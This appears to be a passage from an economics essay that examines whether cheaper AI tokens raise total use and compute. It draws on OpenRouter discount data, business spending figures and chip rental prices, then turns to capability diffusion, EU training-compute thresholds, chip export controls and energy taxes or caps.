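*Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago. Over those two years, models also became more capable and businesses learned how to use them. Isolating the effect of price requires a case where the price changed and little else did.

A discount in the summer of 2026 comes close. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter's customers got 50% off Terra and Luna, and OpenAI's own price cuts three days later came on top. Sol, the most capable of the three models, stayed at full price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use with the weeks before. The spending column below is a rough calculation that ignores the first three days, when the discount was smaller:

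| Model | Price (before = 100) | Tokens | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10 | 13.8 times | 1.4 times |
| Terra | 40 | 5.6 times | 2.2 times |
| Sol | 100 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

Spending rose on both discounted models, so the elasticity for each was above 1. Much of the increase came from customers switching from other models, as with the companies in Demirer's data. Terra and Luna's share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and about three-quarters of that gain came from other AI companies. Total use of rival models rose slightly over several weeks, but paid use of OpenRouter grew by about 9% a week on average in 2026, so the small rise suggests that the discounts drew customers away from rivals.

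The prices of Terra and Luna doubled when the discount ended, but over the next six days, daily use of the two models was 38% above its average during the discount. Only about a third of the customers who had tried them kept using them, so those who stayed must have been large and growing quickly. Six days is a short time, but other causes of growth outweighed the price increase during that period.

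Demirer and colleagues found something similar for models launched in 2025. Most launches barely changed the trend in total tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew almost all its users from its predecessor. But Google's cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to expand the market, which is the best sign in their data that low prices bring in new uses.

According to EconoTimes, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, while spending grew 7.6-fold. If the 83% fall in price caused all of the growth in use, the elasticity is about 2.1. But if use would have grown tenfold anyway, because of better models and new customers, lower prices account for only a further 4.4-fold increase, and the elasticity is about 0.8. The price cuts raised spending only if use would have grown less than 7.6-fold without them, and nobody knows how much it would have grown.

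OpenRouter also publishes its own elasticity measure, which fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth. The second-quarter figure is over three times the highest value Fouquet and Pearson found in two centuries of lighting, and it probably reflects growth that had little to do with price. If so, the later decline may mean that this other growth slowed, not that buyers became less sensitive to price.

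In the four weeks to mid-November, tokens rose 39% and spending did not grow. If spending stays flat while the price falls, the measured elasticity is 1. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, mistakenly took the figures as a sign that the Jevons paradox is weakening, with the elasticity falling "ever closer to zero". At an elasticity of zero, token use would not have grown and spending would have fallen by more than a quarter.

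Ramp's data also show spending levelling off. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that spending on AI by Ramp's business customers rose only 1.65% in October, while the average price of a token fell 21% in a month. Just 1% of businesses provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. The median company spends about $16 per employee a month, compared with $10,200 at the median company in the top 1%. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and their spending has fallen since the summer. Demand could still grow if AI becomes as useful to other departments as it is to programmers, but so far only customer service shows much sign of this, with its share up from 0.8% in June to 13.3%.

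How companies respond to lower AI prices seems to depend on what they sell. CFi.CN's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenRouter's figures, says that large companies tend to keep the savings, while growing companies with AI at the centre of their products use more AI.

Anthropic's accounts suggest stronger demand. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) cites the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, which shows revenue up 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. When Opus 4.5 made each task cheaper in November 2025, quarterly sales growth rose from 48% to 132%, and Tunguz infers an elasticity well above 1. But Opus 4.5 was also a better model than the one it replaced, so its low price can't explain all of the increase.

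The prospectus and the payment data do not directly contradict each other. Ramp's data leave out large contracts signed directly with AI companies and sales through cloud providers, which bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. The revenue figures also end in June, before the slowdown. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic's dollar growth stalled in the third quarter too.

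### From tokens to compute

These figures measure tokens or money, but Jevons's claim is about the resource itself, which for AI is compute and the electricity that powers it. A token from a small model takes much less compute than one from a large model. Companies also store and reuse the results of processing text that customers send repeatedly, and charge up to 90% less for that text. The compute behind OpenRouter's sales grew 7.6-fold in 2026 if compute per token fell as fast as the price, and 44-fold if it did not fall at all.

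Spending is no better as a measure, because a price can fall without any change in efficiency. Take an elasticity of 0.5 and halve the price, with every quantity starting at 100:

| Why the price halves | Tokens | Spending | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller accepts a lower profit margin | 141 | 71 | 141 |
| Each token needs half the compute | 141 | 71 | 71 |

In both cases, customers see the same price and behave the same way, and spending falls by 29%, but compute rises by 41% in one case and falls by 29% in the other. The flat spending of autumn 2026 therefore does not refute the Jevons paradox. If an AI company's sales stay the same while its profit margin shrinks from 60% to 40%, its spending on providing the service rises by half. That wouldn't confirm the paradox either, because the extra compute would come from competition between sellers rather than efficiency.

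The rent for chips is a more direct sign of demand for compute. Tunguz reports that specialist cloud companies raised their rents for older AI chips by 48% over the year to November 2026. CoreWeave, one of them, charged 30% to 50% more when customers renewed their leases. Rents on ageing equipment rarely rise this much unless demand is growing faster than supply. But AI companies also rent chips to train new models and to run products that neither Ramp nor OpenRouter tracks, so the rents do not show that cheaper tokens caused the shortage.

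Even a full count of compute would miss part of AI's effect on energy use. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, stress the indirect effects that arise when AI changes how people work and what they buy. For instance, a model that writes more persuasive advertisements could increase the energy used by factories and lorries while using little itself. In a rough projection by He and colleagues, the extra energy used outside data centres in the United States alone exceeds the electricity that all the world's data centres used in 2024.

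The writer Andy Masley replies, much as Ruderman did about appliances, that rebound is not always harmful, because people who use more AI presumably get something they value. This is a good answer to anyone who treats extra use as waste, but it is less convincing where the price of electricity leaves out pollution damage, because some of that damage harms people who never used the AI.

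## Consequences for AI regulation, export controls and energy policy

Efficiency also affects who can build AI. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of such falls in cost. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the developers with the most compute tend to reach new capabilities first.

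Suppose a model that can find security flaws in software costs $100 million to train, and this cost falls by two-thirds each year. A leading developer has a constant training budget of $100 million, a smaller company has $10 million and a university group has $1 million.

| Year | Cost of matching the original model | Value of the leader's $100 million at year-0 efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
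| 2 | $11 million | $900 million |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $8.1 billion |

The company can afford the original model soon after year 2, and the university group soon after year 4. By then the leader is training models that would have cost over $8 billion at the start.

The leader can still buy ten times as much compute as the company, but that helps only while the extra makes a useful difference. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and smaller developers could catch up. In share trading, by contrast, a slight advantage over a rival can be worth a lot.

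Leaders' budgets have also risen. According to *Trends in AI*, a collection of statistics from the research institute Epoch AI, the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year. If the leader's budget grew at that rate and the company's stayed the same, the leader would outspend the company about 120 to 1 after two years.

### How reinvestment resembles rebound

If the threefold gain in the example comes entirely from better algorithms, the leader could train last year's model with a third of the compute. Instead, it uses the same amount of compute to train a better model, which is a rebound of 100%. If its budget grows, the rebound exceeds 100% only to the extent that the efficiency gain caused the growth.

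Unlike a driver who travels more because each kilometre costs less, an AI developer may enlarge its training runs because a rival is about to release a better model, and it might do so even if efficiency had not improved. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has recently grown by only 49% a year. Most of the growth therefore comes from higher spending, but we can't infer from this how much developers would have spent without better algorithms.

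Developers also don't always put their savings into a larger training run. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 analysis of why GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text, and applied it to a smaller model.

### How quickly capabilities spread

Estimates of progress in training efficiency vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 chips to train in 2022 would have needed roughly 1,000 in 2024. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho estimates a gain of about tenfold a year and gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Developers rarely publish how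 much compute they used. Ho also suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data rather than better algorithms.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates catch-up progress at 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that a few wasteful models, such as xAI's Grok 3, drive the result, because later developers could easily match them with less compute. This objection matters for measuring the best available methods but less for the access effect, since a rival catching up with Grok 3 also benefits from its wastefulness.

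These figures allow a rough prediction of how far a developer with less compute will trail the leader:

lag in years = log(g) / log(k × c)

Here g is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, k is the yearly efficiency gain and c is the yearly growth in the follower's compute. With a tenfold gap, and a follower whose compute grows fivefold a year like the leader's, the results are:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Predicted lag |
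|---|---|
| None | 17 months |
| 2-fold | 12 months |
| 10-fold | 7 months |
| 50-fold | 5 months |

Researchers have measured similar lags. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's general index of ability. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 on private ones. The private figure is probably more reliable, because developers can tune their models to public tests.

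The agreement is weak evidence for any particular efficiency rate, because the prediction changes little between a 10-fold and a 50-fold gain. Even in the first row of the table, followers would eventually catch up just by buying more compute.

Small developers may benefit less from algorithmic progress than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer model designs and found that the newer ones' advantage grows with the size of the training run. A decade of progress may have cut the compute needed for very small runs by only a factor of 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for large ones. However, the experiments were small, and the results for frontier models are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude.

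People who download an open-weight model do not have to pay to train it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in these models' cyber capabilities at six to seven months. It also reports that one of them, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare defences between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its spread, a period of months on current figures. This would require leading developers to test their models and share what they find.

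### Rules based on training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

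*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is currently the best measure for identifying models that need closer examination, partly because it correlates with capability and risk. Efficiency gains weaken that correlation. GPT-4 (2023) took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scores 126 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026, scores 148 but took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

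Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. It would have to fall to keep covering every model as capable as GPT-4. If training efficiency triples every year, matching GPT-4's abilities will take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP after three years. If efficiency grows tenfold every year, it will take about 2 × 10^22. A threshold that low would cover many small developers. Covering only the leading models would require a higher threshold, because frontier training runs keep growing. Grok 4, from 2025, used about 50 times the EU's threshold. Epoch AI expects around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

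France and Germany want the EU to raise its training-compute threshold for "systemic" AI models, to spare local companies the regulatory burden, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which does not need a full vote of the European Parliament. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes regular reviews with expert advice. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, and the threshold was still 10^25 operations in September.

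The threshold counts only training compute, and *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a developer can also raise a model's performance by giving it more compute when it answers. Raising or lowering the threshold would not fix this omission. The Act lets the Commission designate models below the threshold based on their capabilities, which seems a better way to deal with efficient models than lowering the threshold for everyone. But testing capabilities is harder than counting operations, and the Commission has to know a model exists before it can test it.

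If efficiency keeps improving, even a well-chosen threshold may stop working. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors, or even on a single consumer graphics chip.

### Export controls on AI chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. When DeepSeek released R1, critics of the controls argued that a Chinese company had shown how to manage with fewer chips. On this view, the controls give Chinese developers a stronger reason to economise, and the resulting efficiency gains let them reach a given capability with less compute (the access effect). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and speculatively guesses ten times that for OpenAI's o1.

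Supporters of the controls drew the opposite conclusion. If better software gets more out of every chip, China loses more with each chip it cannot buy. American companies can also adopt DeepSeek's published methods and apply them to far more chips. Nadella's prediction of rising demand supports their view as well, because companies need chips to serve customers as well as to train models.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho examines whether efficiency could make up for having a tenth of the compute. A developer short of chips can invent better methods, copy its rivals' methods or train on the output of its rivals' models. Inventing methods, if anything, favours rich companies, which can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Leaders and followers can both copy each other's methods. Training on a stronger model's output favours the follower, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two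 other Chinese companies of doing this with Claude. Ho guesses that such training shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

The lag formula suggests that both sides are partly right. If stricter controls widened the compute gap from tenfold to twentyfold, the Chinese lag would grow from 17 months to 22 without efficiency gains, but only from 7 months to 9 with tenfold gains each year. Efficiency gains would therefore reduce the delay added by the stricter controls from about five months to two. But two months of rapid progress may matter as much as five months of slow progress, and the leader would keep its advantage in compute throughout.

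The critics are therefore right that chip controls will not keep a particular capability out of China permanently. The controls can still help keep American developers ahead, provided that they actually limit China's supply. Ho does not expect the gap to narrow much in the next two or three years, but smuggling, rented computing and better Chinese chips make the longer run uncertain. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI chips to improve substantially by 2030, although the controls constrain the company's main ways of scaling up.

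### Limiting total energy use

An efficiency standard for data centres limits the electricity used per unit of computing and leaves the amount of computing open. With efficiency e, resource price p and price elasticity η, the earlier formula for a single service makes resource use proportional to

e^(η − 1) × p^(−η).

At an elasticity of 1.2, doubling efficiency raises resource use by 15%. A government can prevent this increase by taxing the resource enough to multiply its price by e^((η − 1)/η), where e is the factor by which efficiency improves and η is the elasticity. Here, that means a tax of about 12%. Users still benefit, because the service costs 44% less and they use twice as much of it. Preventing any rebound would take a tax of 100%, which would cancel the fall in the price of the service.

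Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, so an electricity tax has less effect on how much AI people use. If electricity makes up a tenth of the cost, doubling its price raises the cost of computing by 10%, and use falls by about 11% at the same elasticity. The tax would also encourage companies to buy more efficient chips. A tax on compute would reduce use more directly, but it would fall equally on data centres running on coal and on wind power.

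Nobody knows the elasticity well enough to set a tax that produces an exact total. A cap avoids this problem because the government issues permits for a fixed amount of electricity or emissions, and their price rises until demand falls to that amount. When a data centre becomes more efficient, it needs fewer permits and someone else can use them, so total use stays at the cap and the permit price falls. A national cap cannot stop companies from moving their computing abroad, where the extra electricity use may fall outside it.

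Both measures also prevent some use that people value, as Ruderman and Masley would object. The objection is weaker against a tax equal to the pollution damage. Suppose a kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents and its pollution does 5 cents of damage to other people. A user who values it at 12 cents gains 2 cents by buying it, while others lose 5. A 5-cent tax stops that purchase, but a user who values the electricity at 20 cents still buys it, and society gains 5 cents after counting the damage. Such a tax may leave a large rebound, but the remaining use is worth more than it costs, including the damage. A cap chosen only to keep total use from rising could block the second purchase as well as the first.
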